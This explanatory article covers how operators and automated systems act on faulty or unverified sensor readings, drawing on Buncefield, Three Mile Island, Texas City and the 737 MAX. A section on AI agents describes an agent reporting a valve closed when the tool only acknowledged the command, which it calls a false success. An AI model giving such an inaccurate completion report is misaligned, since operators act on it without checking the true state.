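# Acting on wrong or unchecked status reports and sensor readings

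## Status reports, sensor readings and the ways they can be wrong

People who run chemical plants, aircraft, air defences or databases rarely see the thing they control. They work from reports about it, such as a dial reading, a warning lamp, a line in a record or a message that a job is done. A *status report* is any such report that someone or something acts on. The *true state* is the actual condition of the plant, aircraft, target area or computer system, regardless of what any instrument shows. The two usually agree. When they differ, an operator can follow every procedure correctly and still do the wrong thing, because the procedure fits a situation that does not exist. A *corrupted report* is one that differs from the true state because of a fault, an error or an attacker.

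A fuel tank is simple enough to show how this happens. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* gives the example of a tank 20 metres high that holds 10,000 cubic metres when full to the top. It is the final report of a British group of industry, trade unions and regulators that wrote new standards after an explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in 2005. In the example, fuel arrives at 1,200 cubic metres an hour. Each metre of height holds 500 cubic metres, so the level rises four centimetres a minute. A gauge measures the level, and an alarm sounds when the gauge reads 19.72 metres. At 19.92 metres, a second device with its own sensor shuts a valve. These heights allow for the time people and valves need, with five minutes between the alarm and the shut-off level and two more before the fuel reaches the top of the tank.

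### From the tank to the decision

A sensor in a fuel tank converts the height of the fuel into a signal. A cable or radio link carries the signal to a computer, which stores it as a number along with the tank's dimensions and alarm settings. A screen displays the number, and an operator or a program decides whether to stop the flow. If so, the valve has to close. Each step relies only on the output of the previous one, so an early error carries through to every later step.

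At Buncefield, errors had entered at most of these steps. The Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the regulators' account of the underlying causes, begins with petrol flowing into tank 912 from 18:50 on 10 December. At 03:05 the next morning, the gauge stuck. The tank kept filling while the screen showed the old level, and at 05:37 petrol began to spill from the roof vents. The vapour exploded soon after 06:00 and injured more than 40 people.

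The gauge was the first thing to fail. It had stuck 14 times since the end of August, but nobody had entered those occasions in the defect log, and the operations manager did not know how often it failed. The control room had one screen for all the tanks, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of others. The same screen showed a red emergency stop button that nobody had ever connected to anything. Supervisors usually filled tanks until an alarm sounded, so they took silence as a sign to continue. There is also evidence that they had confused which pipeline was filling which tank, in which case even a perfect reading could have misled them.

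Transmission appears to have worked that night, but it can also fail. A loose cable can produce a misleading signal instead of a gap in the data. *Numerical benchmark for damage identification in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) simulates faults in vibration sensors, including a detached cable that produces a wave that quickly dies away and could pass for real movement.

### Kinds of error

Suppose the level in the example tank rises from 18.0 to 19.0 metres in 25 minutes. A gauge that reports every five minutes could go wrong in these ways:

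| Minutes | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True level (m) | 18.0 | 18.2 | 18.4 | 18.6 | 18.8 | 19.0 |
| Constant offset | 17.5 | 17.7 | 17.9 | 18.1 | 18.3 | 18.5 |
| Drift | 18.0 | 18.1 | 18.2 | 18.3 | 18.4 | 18.5 |
| Stuck value | 18.0 | 18.2 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 18.4 |
| Spike | 18.0 | 18.2 | 18.4 | 24.1 | 18.8 | 19.0 |
| Missing value | 18.0 | 18.2 | none | none | 18.8 | 19.0 |

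The names for sensor faults are not fully standard. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) uses "drift" for a constant offset, while the vibration benchmark uses "bias" for a constant error and "drift" for one that grows.

A constant offset is hard to notice because the gauge still rises and falls with the level. How much harm it does depends on the margins. With the alarm at 19.72 metres and the top of the tank at 20, a gauge that reads more than 28 centimetres low will let the tank overflow before the alarm sounds. A gauge that reads high wastes space and sounds the alarm too early, which does less harm.

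A spike of the size in the table is easy to reject, since no pump could raise the level more than five metres in five minutes. A stuck value can be detected only when the quantity being measured should be changing. Later versions of the Buncefield gauging system could raise an alarm when the level reading did not fit the filling data, but on an idle tank this check would not reveal a stuck gauge, because a working gauge would also show a constant level.

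*Tureis* (2026), a paper on sensors in smart homes, separates fail-stop faults, in which the sensor shuts down, from non-fail-stop faults, in which it keeps sending incorrect data. A blank screen is usually better for the tank operator than a wrong number, because the operator can see that the reading is missing. That advantage is lost if the software fills the blank with the last number it received.

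That last number would then be a *stale report*, one that was once true but has not been updated since the state changed. The sensor behind a stale report may be working properly. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in the pipeline feeding Tank 912 rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour, and nobody told the supervisors. Anyone who had calculated from the old rate that the tank would be full in an hour would have had only about 37 minutes. A stale report from a stuck gauge is especially awkward because the old level appears with a current time beside it.

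A *proxy reading* measures something other than the quantity of interest, so the measurement can be exact and the conclusion still wrong. The Buncefield supervisors had no flow readings for two of their three pipelines. In theory they could infer the flow from how fast a tank was filling. But a tank could be supplying road tankers at the same time, so if it gained 600 cubic metres an hour, there might be 600 coming in, or 900 coming in and 300 going out.

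Deliberate falsification differs from all of these because someone chooses the number and will make sure it is plausible, whereas a jammed gauge may only happen to show a plausible level. The opportunity can come from ordinary system settings. At Buncefield, the security settings allowed everyone in the control room to change any parameter, including alarm levels, although the Competent Authority found no indication that this had any bearing on the accident.

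### Unverified is not the same as false

A report is *unverified* until someone compares it with separate evidence, whether or not it is true. Most unverified reports are true. A supervisor who looked at the level of Tank 912 would have seen a true reading at 03:00 and a false one at 04:00. Both were unverified, and nothing on the screen distinguished them. A long run of correct readings would not have made either one verified.

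A gauge can also fail after it has been checked. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* considers a gauge that can fail at any hour of the year. If operators reliably check it before each delivery, only a failure during a delivery can cause an overfill. If the gauge fails λ times a year on average and the tank is being filled for *t* of the year's 8,760 hours, such failures occur at a rate of λ × *t*/8760 a year. A gauge that fails once a year, on a tank that fills for 876 hours a year, would then fail during a delivery about once in ten years. The check before delivery would not catch these failures. The Buncefield gauge stuck about eight hours into a delivery, so a check at the start would probably have found it working.

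### False alarms and missed alarms

An alarm is a status report with only two values. It can be wrong by sounding when the condition it reports is absent (a *false alarm*) or by staying silent when the condition is present (a *missed alarm*). With a given gauge, whoever sets the level at which the alarm sounds can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

The reason is noise. Suppose the tank stands correctly filled at 19.52 metres, and single readings scatter around the true level with a standard deviation of five centimetres. The gauge reports every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day. If the errors follow a normal distribution and each is independent of the last (real ones are less tidy), the arithmetic comes out like this:

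| Alarm level | False alarms per day, tank correctly filled | Chance that one reading misses a true level of 19.72 m |
|---|---|---|
| 19.62 m | about 66 | 2% |
| 19.67 m | about 4 | 16% |
| 19.72 m | about 1 in 11 days | 50% |

Some readings from a properly filled tank are higher than some from an overfilled one, so no alarm threshold can classify every reading correctly. In practice, the level in an overfilled tank keeps rising and a later reading will trip the alarm. A miss therefore mostly delays the alarm, which matters because the operator has only seven minutes.

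Even small false-alarm rates add up. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) tests detectors on plant data at 30-second intervals, where a 0.1% false-alarm rate produces roughly three false alarms a day and a 1% rate roughly 29. Adding sensors increases the number further. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) considers 100,000 channels, each tested once a second. Limiting the whole system to one false alarm every ten days would require an alarm threshold of almost seven standard deviations on each channel, and the paper warns that thresholds this high can hide faults that develop slowly.

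Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, tested the trade-off between misses and false alarms. Student pilots kept a cursor on target while an imperfect alert warned them of approaching aircraft. One version of the alert made 10 misses and 10 false alarms across 80 aircraft. The other had a lower threshold and made 4 misses and 16 false alarms, also 20 errors in total. With more false alarms, the pilots complied less with the alert but did better at the tracking task. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that misses appear to be worse than false alarms.

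A better gauge reduces both errors. Designers can also delay the alarm. According to *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023), a laxer limit on blood oxygen monitors may miss more episodes of low oxygen, but a 15-second delay before the alarm would cut false alarms by 60%. The delay also leaves 15 seconds less to respond. That is acceptable in the tank, where it amounts to one centimetre of fuel, but a patient may have less time to spare. Another common method is hysteresis, which *OperAItor* (2026), a system for running chemical processes with AI, uses to stop an alarm from flickering on and off near its limit. The alarm starts when the reading reaches *L* and clears only when it falls below *L* − *h*.

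### What makes a check independent

An *independent check* compares a report with evidence from outside the channel that produced it. Reading a gauge twice is not an independent check, because a stuck gauge gives the same number both times and the agreement looks reassuring. A colleague who reads the same screen adds no evidence about the actual level either. At Buncefield, three alarms depended on one gauge, and when it stuck below their settings, none of them sounded.

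To check a fuel level with a dipstick, someone climbs the tank, lowers a graduated rod or tape through a hatch and sees where the fuel wets it. This doesn't rely on the gauge, cable, database or screen, so a fault in any of them can make the displayed level differ from the dipstick reading. The two measurements can still share an error. If a technician once calibrated the gauge against a misread dipstick, a later dipstick reading with the same mistake will agree with the gauge.

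*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* grades checks by how much the checker depends on the person whose work is being checked. The lowest grade is for checks where there is no justifiable reason to expect the checker to notice what the first person missed. In one of its examples, a supervisor sees for himself that a valve is closed, but he relied on the operator to tell him which valve to check, so it may be the wrong one. The guidance applies the same test to alarms. An alarm is completely independent only if the sensor, the device that sounds the warning, the operator who responds and the valve that finally closes are all different from those in the other layers of protection.

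Separate pieces of equipment can fail together. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, defines *common-cause failures* as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". When the components are sources of information, one cause makes several supposedly separate sources wrong at the same time. The University of Idaho's *Common cause failures* lists miscalibration, improper maintenance, vibration, temperature and contaminants among the typical causes.

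Sensors are much more likely to fail together when their failures can share a cause. Suppose two level sensors each fail on one occasion in a thousand. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. If a tenth of each sensor's failures come from a cause that disables both, they fail together about once in ten thousand, a hundred times more often, and buying better sensors of the same make may not help much. For this reason the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, warned in 1999 that common-cause failures can be a major cause of breakdown in highly redundant systems, and gave the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island as one example. Common-cause failures also limit schemes in which several sensors vote.

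*On the definition of common-cause failures*, a technical note from the nuclear field, points out that the term has no standard definition, so whether two failures have a common cause depends partly on the definition used. The gauge on Tank 912 stuck, and the independent high-level switch that should have closed the pipeline valves did not work. The installers had left off a padlock that held the switch's test lever in the working position, apparently because they thought the padlock was there to stop tampering. These are different mechanical faults, and they would probably not count as a common-cause event under the NRC criteria, which require a single shared cause and a mechanism that couples the failures. But the same contractor had installed the switch and maintained the gauge, and the same site management had failed to follow up the faults in either. These connections matter more than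 the label when estimating how likely both devices are to be out of order on the same night.

### AI agents as readers and writers of reports

An *AI agent* is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools, for example to run code or edit a database. The software developer Simon Willison writes, "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", where LLM stands for large language model. In each round the model writes a tool call, which names a tool and supplies its inputs, such as a level-reading tool and the number of a tank. Ordinary software executes the call and returns a result as text, such as a level of 18.4 metres and a time of 03:05. The model processes that text and produces either another call or a final answer to the user, as Curiosity's *The agent loop* explains. The result may be a measurement, an old record, an error message or only a notice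 that the system has accepted a command. These results are the agent's only information about the current state of the tank.

Every tool result is a status report that the agent reads, open to all the errors above, and the final answer is a status report that the agent writes. An operator may act on "delivery stopped, valve closed" without looking at the tool results. The message can be wrong even if every result was true. For example, the agent sends the command to close the valve, the tool returns "accepted", and the valve jams. That would be a false success, a claim that a task is complete when the state of the system shows that it is not. Someone could similarly mistake an acknowledged alarm for a fixed problem. In *OperAItor*, alarms go to a human operator or to LLM agents, and acknowledging an alarm does not change the process that set it off. An operator who asks the agent whether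 it is sure may get only a second reading of the same results. To find out whether the valve has closed, the operator needs a position sensor on the valve that the agent's message does not depend on, or someone to go and look.

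## Plant instruments that did not show the true state

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open in the second reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A light in the control room gave the operators the impression that it had closed, because the light responded to the command to close the valve, not to the valve's position. A tool that returns "accepted" when an agent orders a valve shut works in much the same way. This kind of indication, a *command echo*, shows that an order was sent and looks the same whether or not the order had any effect.

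Official inquiries have reconstructed in detail what the instruments showed at Three Mile Island and in two 2005 accidents, at BP's Texas City refinery and at Buncefield. The instruments went wrong in a different way each time, and a different inexpensive test would have exposed each error.

### The relief valve at Three Mile Island

The water that cools the core of such a reactor would boil at ordinary pressure, so the plant keeps it under high pressure with a *pressurizer*, a tank connected to the cooling loop that holds water with a cushion of steam on top. The relief valve sits at the top of the tank. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which John Kemeny chaired, the valve opened correctly when the pressure rose that morning but failed to close when the pressure fell. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The operators could have stopped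 the leak by closing a second valve on the same line, the block valve, but they believed the relief valve had closed.

They then drew a wrong conclusion from a different reading. They had no gauge for the water above the core, and judged it from the level in the pressurizer. This proxy works as long as the rest of the loop contains only liquid. Let *W* be the total volume of water, *L* the volume of the loop without the pressurizer, *S* the volume of any steam in that part of the loop, and *P* the volume of water in the pressurizer. If we ignore changes in the density of the water, then

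*P* = *W* − *L* + *S*

With no steam in the loop, *P* rises and falls exactly with *W*. Once the pressure drops far enough for water in the loop to boil, *S* grows and pushes water up into the pressurizer. Suppose, with invented round numbers, that the loop holds 300 cubic metres and the pressurizer starts with 20 cubic metres of water. The leak removes 30 cubic metres of water, and 35 cubic metres of steam form in the loop. The pressurizer now holds 25 cubic metres, so its level has risen even though the reactor has lost nearly a tenth of its water.

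An emergency system had started automatically and was injecting 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators' training had conditioned them to keep the water in the pressurizer at a specified level, and they feared that the plant was "going solid", or filling completely with water. Without a cushion of steam, a small change in water volume can cause a large change in pressure. So they cut the injection to less than 100 gallons a minute, which reduced the flow into the loop by more than 200 cubic metres an hour. Much of the core was uncovered for extended periods, and the metal cladding failed on around 90% of the fuel rods. The Commission concluded that full injection would have prevented the damage even with the relief valve stuck open.

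The falling pressure in the control room readings was inconsistent with an overfull plant. Pumping too much water into a closed loop should raise both the pressure and the pressurizer level, but the pressure was falling while the level rose. The panel also showed the temperature, which together with the pressure determines whether water boils. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island pointed out that nothing on the panel showed directly that this combination meant steam, so the operators had to infer it themselves.

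An inexpensive way to check a command echo is *position feedback*. A switch on the valve itself detects whether it is open or closed, and an alarm sounds if the valve has not reached the commanded position within a few seconds. The switch can fail too, but its reading will sometimes differ from the command, whereas a command echo always matches it. Inspecting the light would not have helped, because it was working as designed.

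### The tower at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at Texas City restarted a distillation tower after a month of maintenance. The tower was 52 metres tall and separated a flammable liquid into lighter and heavier parts. Its level transmitter covered a span of only 1.5 metres, within the bottom 2.7 metres of the tower. CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), from the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, sets the transmitter's readings against the levels that investigators calculated afterwards:

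| Time | Transmitter reading | Level this indicated (m) | True level (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 05:00 | 99% | 2.73 | 4 |
| 11:16 | 93% | 2.64 | 20 |
| 11:50 | 88% | 2.56 | 30 |
| 12:42 | 80% | 2.44 | 43 |
| 13:04 | 78% | 2.41 | 48 |

Before the day shift arrived, the night operator had filled the tower to more than a metre above the top of the level transmitter's range. The startup procedure called for a reading of 50%, but the operator filled the tower to a reading of 99%, as crews often did. In earlier startups, the level had usually dropped sharply once liquid began to circulate. If it dropped too far, the loss of flow could shut down or damage the furnace that heated the liquid.

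The reading later fell because the liquid was warming up. The transmitter measured the level using the buoyancy of a body hanging in the liquid. As long as the surface is somewhere along that body, a higher level means more buoyancy. Once the liquid covers the body completely, its buoyancy depends only on the liquid's density. The operators lit the furnace at 09:55, and the reading fell as the liquid heated up and became less dense. In the simplest model, where the reading of a flooded transmitter is proportional to density, a fall from 97% at the restart to 78% corresponds to liquid about a fifth less dense.

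Several instruments at Three Mile Island also went out of range, but their readings went off scale, so the operators could at least tell that information was missing. The Texas City reading stayed between 0 and 100% and declined smoothly, as the crew expected from earlier startups.

A *mass balance*, which subtracts what has come out from what has gone in and compares the result with the change in level, would have exposed the error. The tower held about 11.3 cubic metres of liquid per metre of height. Based on the investigators' levels, its contents grew by roughly 2.5 cubic metres a minute between the restart at 09:51 and 12:42. Some of this was expansion from the heat, but even if we allow a generous quarter for that, about 1.9 cubic metres a minute were still coming in.

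The outflow reading was wrong as well. The board operator, who ran the unit from the control room, had closed the valve through which the heavier liquid should have left the tower. Little or nothing was leaving, but the meter still showed 4,300 barrels a day (about half a cubic metre a minute). Even after subtracting this false outflow, the surplus would have filled the transmitter's span in about twelve minutes, so a reading that declined for nearly three hours could not have been right. A mass balance can therefore still work when one of its inputs is wrong, if the error is small compared with the imbalance. It would fail if errors in both flows happened to cancel, or if someone falsified the readings to agree.

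The alarms gave no better protection. The first, which depended on the transmitter, sounded at 03:09 when the reading was 72% and stayed on until the explosion ten hours later. The second had its own sensor and should have sounded at 2.4 metres, but it never did, and nobody reported the fault because they hadn't noticed it.

At 12:41 the pressure in the tower rose, and the operators opened a valve to vent it. Shortly after 13:00, liquid reached the top of the tower and ran into a pipe that led down to three relief valves. These opened for six minutes and released the liquid into a drum with a tall stack open to the air. The drum had a high-level alarm, in whose float investigators later found corrosion and a hole, and it also did not sound. The board operator noticed this and kept trying to reduce the pressure, believing that gas was still trapped in the tower. Liquid shot out of the stack,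 and the vapour ignited at 13:20. The explosion and fires killed 15 people and injured 180. All the dead had been in or near office trailers close to the drum.

### The gauge and the switch at Buncefield

After the gauge on Tank 912 stuck at 03:05, petrol kept flowing in at 550 cubic metres an hour or more. By the time the tank overflowed at 05:37, at least 1,400 cubic metres, almost a quarter of its capacity, had entered without any change on the screen. Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* (2006) gives the investigators' earlier estimate that the tank should have been full by 05:20.

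A *rate-of-change check* would have caught this. Suppose an alarm sounds if the displayed volume has not changed for ten minutes during a delivery. At 550 cubic metres an hour, the tank should gain about 92 cubic metres in that time, or 1.5% of its capacity, which should be easy to detect. The alarm would have sounded at about 03:15, more than two hours before the overflow. There would sometimes be false alarms, because road tankers could be drawing petrol out as fast as the pipeline delivered it, but each would only require someone to look at the tank. The same check would not have raised an alarm at Texas City, where the readings changed steadily all morning.

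Buncefield may already have had such a check, although the Competent Authority mentions one only in later versions of the gauging system. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre describes a "movement" function on the installed system. An operator could enter whether a tank was meant to be filling or emptying, and the system could raise an alarm if the level did not change accordingly. It appears that nobody had set this up correctly for Tank 912 that night and the operators did not use the function as intended. The two accounts may refer to different features. If the Joint Research Centre is right, the site lacked the practice of using the function, and a newer gauge alone would not have changed that.

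The supervisors kept a small alarm clock in the control room, mainly to follow the boundaries between batches of fuel in one of the pipelines and occasionally to remind themselves that a tank was nearly full. The clock did not depend on the gauge, so it would have kept working after the gauge stuck. But to set it correctly, the supervisors needed to know how fast the tank was filling, which they could not read directly.

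The last defence was the independent high-level switch. In this design, the rising lid of the tank lifts a weight that moves a magnet, which trips the switch and closes the pipeline valves. A lever let technicians test the switch without filling the tank. Raising the lever simulated a full tank, and the horizontal position was for normal use. The lever also had a lower position, which was useful only where the same model guarded against low levels, and which disabled the switch on Tank 912.

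Without its padlock, the lever could stay in the lower position after a test, or drop into it later. A technician could correctly find that the switch worked, yet leave it disabled by testing it. Testing more often would have created more chances for this to happen. Checking the lever's position after every test would have been better, for the same reason that position feedback works better than a light showing only that a command was sent.

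Outside the control room, a white vapour cloud spread until it was about 360 metres across. Members of the public and tanker drivers saw it and alerted the staff, who pressed the fire alarm at 06:01. The alarm started the firefighting water pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. By then more than 250,000 litres of petrol had escaped.

### Did the operators ignore the evidence?

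Some investigations of Three Mile Island named operator error as the fundamental cause. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island agreed that the accident would have been minor if the operators had kept the emergency cooling on, but it did not accept this as an explanation. It did find that the operators "did not heed other indications". How much blame they deserve for this depends on what they could have understood from those indications at the time.

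More than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. The printer that listed the alarms ran more than an hour behind and at one point jammed. Even before the accident, a shift supervisor testified to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, he had never seen fewer than 52 alarms lit. With that many lit every day, operators would learn little from seeing another one. A maintenance tag was also already covering the light for one of the emergency feedwater valves.

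A similar event at another plant is better evidence against carelessness at Three Mile Island. In September 1977, the same kind of relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor, also built by Babcock & Wilcox. The pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators there also interfered with the emergency injection, apparently because they relied on the level. The consequences were minor because the reactor was running at 9% power and the block valve was shut after about 20 minutes. Two crews made the same mistake from the same pair of readings, which suggests that the fault lay mainly in what operators had learned to trust. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote a memorandum urging that operators receive clear instructions, but they received none. I think the operators saw the falling pressure but gave it too little weight, as they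 had more or less been trained to do.

The case against the Texas City operators is stronger. According to EHS Today's *BP* (2005), BP's final report treated the failure of staff to follow procedures as a critical factor in the explosion. The crew had filled the tower past the prescribed level, kept its outlet closed for about three hours and worked with a high-level alarm lit throughout. EHS Today's *CSB on Refinery Blast* reports that BP stood by its decision to discipline employees even though its interim investigation had assumed the redundant alarms did not work.

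The CSB found that the board operator's screen showed the product leaving the unit but not the liquid entering it, so he could not read a mass balance from it. The night shift's only entry in the control room log was "ISOM: Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with", where ISOM is the unit and "raff" is the liquid. The operator was also running two other units and was probably tired from working 12-hour shifts on 29 or more consecutive days. The only supervisor with experience of the unit left at 10:47 for a family emergency.

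Staff had reported the level transmitter as faulty before the restart, but supervisors had postponed the repair because the schedule left too little time. On 22 March a supervisor stopped technicians who were testing the alarms, then initialled the startup procedure, falsely recording the tests as complete. The operators broke a rule when they overfilled the tower, which took the transmitter out of its range. After that, the hours of feed with the outlet closed were one of the few signs they had of how far the level had risen.

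At Buncefield, the supervisors knew the gauge was unreliable. When it stuck, they sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, and one of them asked for a backup high-level switch. They worked 12-hour shifts, sometimes 84 hours in a week, but had resisted the hiring of another supervisor because it would have reduced their overtime pay. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of other information, may have contributed, but the site gave them few other sources to consult.

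The clearest warnings in all three cases had come earlier, when there was time to act on them. Besides the Davis-Besse memorandum, the Texas City stack had had eight serious releases in previous years, and most startups of the unit had produced high liquid levels in the tower. Neither BP nor Amoco, the previous owner, investigated them. At Buncefield, the switch on Tank 912 was known to be broken by early April 2004, yet the tank stayed in use for about three months until a new switch arrived. It is more accurate to say that the organisations ignored warnings than that the operators did so on the day.

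### Changes to equipment and rules

After Three Mile Island, the NRC required control rooms to have a direct indication of relief-valve position and instruments that show how close the cooling water is to boiling. The direct indication replaced one that showed only the command sent to the valve. The instruments compare pressure and temperature for the operators, who had failed to do so during the accident.

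The urgent recommendations after Texas City were mostly about limiting the harm from an overflow. The CSB asked the American Petroleum Institute, which writes industry standards, for new guidance on keeping occupied trailers away from hazardous areas, and the institute agreed to develop it. The CSB also urged companies to replace open stacks with safer alternatives, such as flares that burn the released vapour. These measures help even when every instrument is wrong. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, fined BP $21 million for 301 violations.

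A separate panel under the former US Secretary of State James Baker reviewed safety at BP's American refineries. According to the Competent Authority's summary, the panel emphasised that protection systems should not rely on operators responding to alarms, and that overfill protection should be independent of the instruments used for normal monitoring. The switch at Buncefield was supposed to meet both conditions, so they are not enough unless someone also makes sure the equipment still works.

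British regulators went furthest on the instruments themselves. The first 16 proposals in the Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* concern keeping fuel inside the tank, and the board called for high-integrity systems to do so. British sites storing large volumes of petrol then committed to upgrading to the standards that the earlier tank example comes from. *Buncefield response*, a page from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, still directs operators to those standards and records that courts convicted five companies and ordered them to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs.

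The manufacturer of the Buncefield switch added a pin that stops the test lever from moving below the horizontal, so the switch no longer depends on someone remembering to replace a padlock.

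## Automatic action on a faulty sensor, and what redundancy can do

At Three Mile Island, Texas City and Buncefield, false readings misled people who had hours to question them. Software that flies an aircraft acts on a reading almost at once. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea shortly after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, another 737 MAX, crashed minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. On both flights, one faulty sensor triggered an automatic system that repeatedly pushed the nose down. Each aircraft had a second sensor of the same kind, but the system did not use it.

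### How one vane brought down the 737 MAX

The sensor measures the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. The 737 has a small vane on each side of the nose that turns to line up with the airflow.

The automatic system was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It lowers the nose when sensor data indicate that the aircraft is close to a stall, according to The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019). It does this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots also adjust the stabiliser with a thumb switch to *trim* the aircraft, so that it holds its attitude without constant pressure on the controls.

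On the Lion Air flight the left vane read about 20 degrees too high. Once the pilots had retracted the wing flaps, the following steps repeated:

1. MCAS compares the reading from the left vane with a limit. The reading exceeds it, so MCAS tilts the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees to push the nose down.
2. The pilot pulls back on the control column and presses the trim switch, which stops MCAS and tilts the stabiliser back.
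3. The pilot releases the switch, and five seconds later MCAS is ready to act again.
4. The reading still exceeds the limit, so MCAS tilts the stabiliser again.

With a working vane, the cycle would end by itself, because lowering the nose reduces the angle of attack until the reading drops below the limit. If the vane reads 20 degrees too high, the reading falls only from 25 to 20 degrees even when the true angle falls from 5 to 0, so the cycle continues. The pilots therefore had to undo every stabiliser movement in full. If they had undone only 2 of the 2.5 degrees each time, the stabiliser would have been 4 degrees further nose-down after eight rounds.

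MCAS did not use the right-hand vane because only one of the 737's two flight control computers ran MCAS on any given flight, and each computer was connected to the vane on its own side. A single sensor seemed good enough to Boeing because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and stop an unwanted trim movement. Indonesia's accident investigators told the victims' families that such assumptions about pilots were consistent with industry guidelines but had "turned out to be incorrect". The flight manuals and pilot training gave no guidance on MCAS, so the crew had to counter a system they had probably never heard of.

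An alert should have told crews that the two vanes disagreed, but Boeing had not implemented it correctly, and it never appeared on the Lion Air aircraft. The missing alert also affected the mechanics, who depend on what crews write down. According to The Independent, the left vane was a second-hand part that nobody had tested properly before fitting it. It had already caused trouble on the previous flight, when a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit helped the crew cope. The *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) by KNKT, the Indonesian investigators, adds that the crew's defect entry after that flight was incomplete and that the fault remained when the aircraft flew again the next morning.

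On the Ethiopian flight, both pilots had evidence of a bad sensor in front of them. The *Preliminary Report* (2019) of Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau describes how the angle-of-attack value became erroneous soon after take-off. The left *stick shaker*, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, then started and continued until near the end of the flight. Because the computers use the angle of attack to correct airspeed and altitude, the left readings of both also became false and drifted away from those on the right.

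Investigators still disagree about why the Ethiopian vane failed. The Ethiopian investigators blamed electrical problems dating from the aircraft's production. The NTSB, the US accident investigation board, found that the vane had broken off after hitting a foreign object, most likely a bird, and said the evidence did not support the electrical explanation. France's accident investigation bureau, BEA (2023), agreed with the Ethiopians about the role of MCAS but wanted more analysis of what the crew did between the loss of the vane and the first MCAS movement. These questions matter for maintenance and training but less for the design of MCAS, since a comparison with the right-hand vane would have exposed the error whatever its cause.

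The redesigned MCAS makes that comparison. According to Boeing, it now turns on only if both vanes agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never acts so strongly that the pilots cannot override it with the control column. Boeing said these changes would prevent the conditions of the Lion Air crash "from ever happening again". The comparison alone could not guarantee that, because two vanes can go wrong in the same way, but the other two changes would limit the damage if they did.

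### What a second and a third sensor add

When two sensors disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the readings alone don't show which. If two vanes read 5 and 25 degrees, for example, their average of 15 is probably wrong too.

With a third vane reading 4 degrees, the software has something to go on. It could take the mean:

(4 + 5 + 25) / 3 ≈ 11.3 degrees

Or it could take the *median*, the middle value when the readings are sorted, which is 5 degrees. If the two matching vanes are right, the true angle is near 4.5, so the mean is almost 7 degrees too high while the median is half a degree off. The gap grows with the error. If the faulty vane reads 60, the mean rises to 23 and the median is still 5.

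The median has this property because one bad reading out of three cannot push it outside the range of the good ones. Suppose the good readings are *a* and *b*, with *a* no larger than *b*, and the bad one is *x*. If *x* is below *a*, the median is *a*. If *x* is above *b*, the median is *b*. If *x* lies between them, the median is *x*, which does no harm. By the same reasoning, 2*m* + 1 sensors can tolerate *m* bad ones, so five can tolerate two.

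In *majority voting*, the software keeps the readings that agree and discards the rest, here keeping 4 and 5 and dropping 25. For readings on a continuous scale, the designer has to decide how close counts as agreement. When an aircraft slips sideways through the air, vanes on opposite sides of the nose read differently even if both work. With a tolerance of 1 degree, the software might then discard a good vane's reading, but with a tolerance of 10 degrees it would accept a reading that was 9 degrees wrong. Choosing the median requires no tolerance, although the software still needs one to decide when to report a fault.

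Extra sensors also bring extra failures. Suppose each vane has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a false reading on a flight, and the failures are independent of each other:

| Arrangement | Chance that the system loses the function | Chance that it acts on a false value |
|---|---|---|
| One vane | None | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two vanes, system switches off if they disagree | About 2 in 1,000 | At most 1 in a million |
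| Three vanes, system uses the median | None from a single failure | At most about 3 in a million |

The redesigned MCAS corresponds to the second row. It will switch off needlessly about twice as often as the original would have acted wrongly, which is worthwhile if the aircraft can fly safely without it. A function the aircraft needs to fly safely requires the third row. These figures depend heavily on the failures being independent.

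### Two frozen vanes at Perpignan

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan, France, killing all seven people on board. XL Airways Germany was about to return the leased aircraft to its owner, Air New Zealand. *Hands across the sea* (David and Sartorius, 2011) gives the French investigators' account. Three days before the flight, workers rinsed dust off the fuselage with water without covering the angle-of-attack sensors. Some of the water got inside and froze when the aircraft reached cruising height. Two of the three sensors stuck at identical values. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, this happened in level flight at about 32,000 feet, and the two sensors stayed in the same position for the rest of the flight.

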